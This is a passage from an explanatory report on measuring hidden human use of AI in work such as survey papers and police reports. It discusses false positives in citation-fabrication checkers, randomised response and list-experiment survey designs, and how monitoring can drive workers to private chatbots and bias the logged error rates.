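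The checks can also be badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI were untraceable. After a reader questioned the figures, he repeated the work using the authors' original files. None of the 939 citations he had called phantoms was fabricated, and his software had garbled many of the references when extracting them from PDFs. He found 13 real fabrications among 9,012 references (0.14%), most of them in papers that his first check had failed to read.

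Most of those 13 combined parts of real publications with invented details, such as a genuine subject with made-up authors, and the improved software initially flagged only five of the 13 as likely fabrications. İlter found the others by reviewing the doubtful cases by hand. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabrications after manual checks. An employer that punished people based on the initial list would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

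Even a perfect citation checker would find only citations to cases that don't exist. It would miss a real case cited for an argument it doesn't support, and most AI-assisted work has no citations to check.

#### Anonymous survey designs

Researchers can also design a survey so that a "yes" doesn't reveal whether the person has something to admit. In one method, randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin, then says "yes" if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. If 60% of people say "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% are honest answers from half the group, so about 20% of the whole group have something to admit. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) applies the same idea to watermarks, the hidden patterns that some AI systems leave in text. Researchers could then estimate how much text came from AI without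 exposing any one writer.

In another method, the list experiment, people report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Half of them get an additional, sensitive statement. If their average is 1.34 and the other half's is 1.20, about 14% must have counted the sensitive statement. According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), this works only if people count honestly and the sensitive statement doesn't change which of the other statements they count.

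Sehgal and colleagues used a list experiment, which conceals individual answers, to estimate that 14.2% of 1,996 Prolific workers had used AI on a task. That was not significantly more than the 11.3% who admitted it when asked directly, and both figures were far below what the ChatGPT histories suggested. Anonymity may not have helped because these workers had little to fear. Researchers had paid them for all 60 AI-assisted tasks in which the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Anonymity also can't reveal uses that people have forgotten or don't think of as AI help. In the caption-writing experiment, paying people for accurate predictions changed far more answers than anonymity did here.

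The list experiment also needs many participants. It had almost four times as many as the direct question, but its estimate was still less precise, with a range of 9.7% to 18.7%. And engineers can't learn from an anonymous total which tool failed or how.

Anonymous surveys could be more useful when combined with audits. Suppose a survey shows that officers in one precinct use AI for 40% of their reports and officers in a similar precinct use it for 10%. Audits find mistakes in 2.4% of reports in the first precinct and 2.1% in the second. AI use is 30 percentage points higher in the first precinct and the mistake rate is 0.3 points higher, which would mean that the error rate is one percentage point higher with AI than without it. The department would learn this without finding out who used AI. But this estimate would be reliable only if the precincts were alike in other ways. If the first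 one relies on AI because it is short of staff, tired officers may be causing the additional mistakes.

### Monitoring and private accounts

Employers who monitor AI use may lead some workers to hide it. A police officer who knows that the department logs every use of its official tool can paste notes into a chatbot on a personal phone instead. The department then has no record of that use, and the suspect's details may end up on another company's computers.

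Hidden uses are unlikely to be typical. Suppose the department starts logging the 4,000 AI reports from the first example, and officers then write 1,000 of them, the rushed or careless ones with an error rate of 6%, on private accounts. The log now shows 3,000 reports with 60 mistakes, so the official AI error rate falls from 3% to 2%. The other 60 AI-assisted mistakes are counted as the officers' own, and the error rate for reports "without AI" rises to 2.6%. Even though every entry in the log is accurate, the department would wrongly conclude that reports written with AI have fewer errors than those written without it.

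None of these studies measured private AI use before and after an employer began monitoring, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It is probably larger when supervisors can use the logs to discipline officers for relying on AI, because officers then have a good reason to switch to a private chatbot on their phones. They have much less to fear from the official tool if an independent body holds the logs and releases only totals. The department could also discourage switching by making the official tool better than a private chatbot, for example by connecting it to the bodycam video. Occasional audits of finished reports would still be necessary, because they also cover work done with private accounts.
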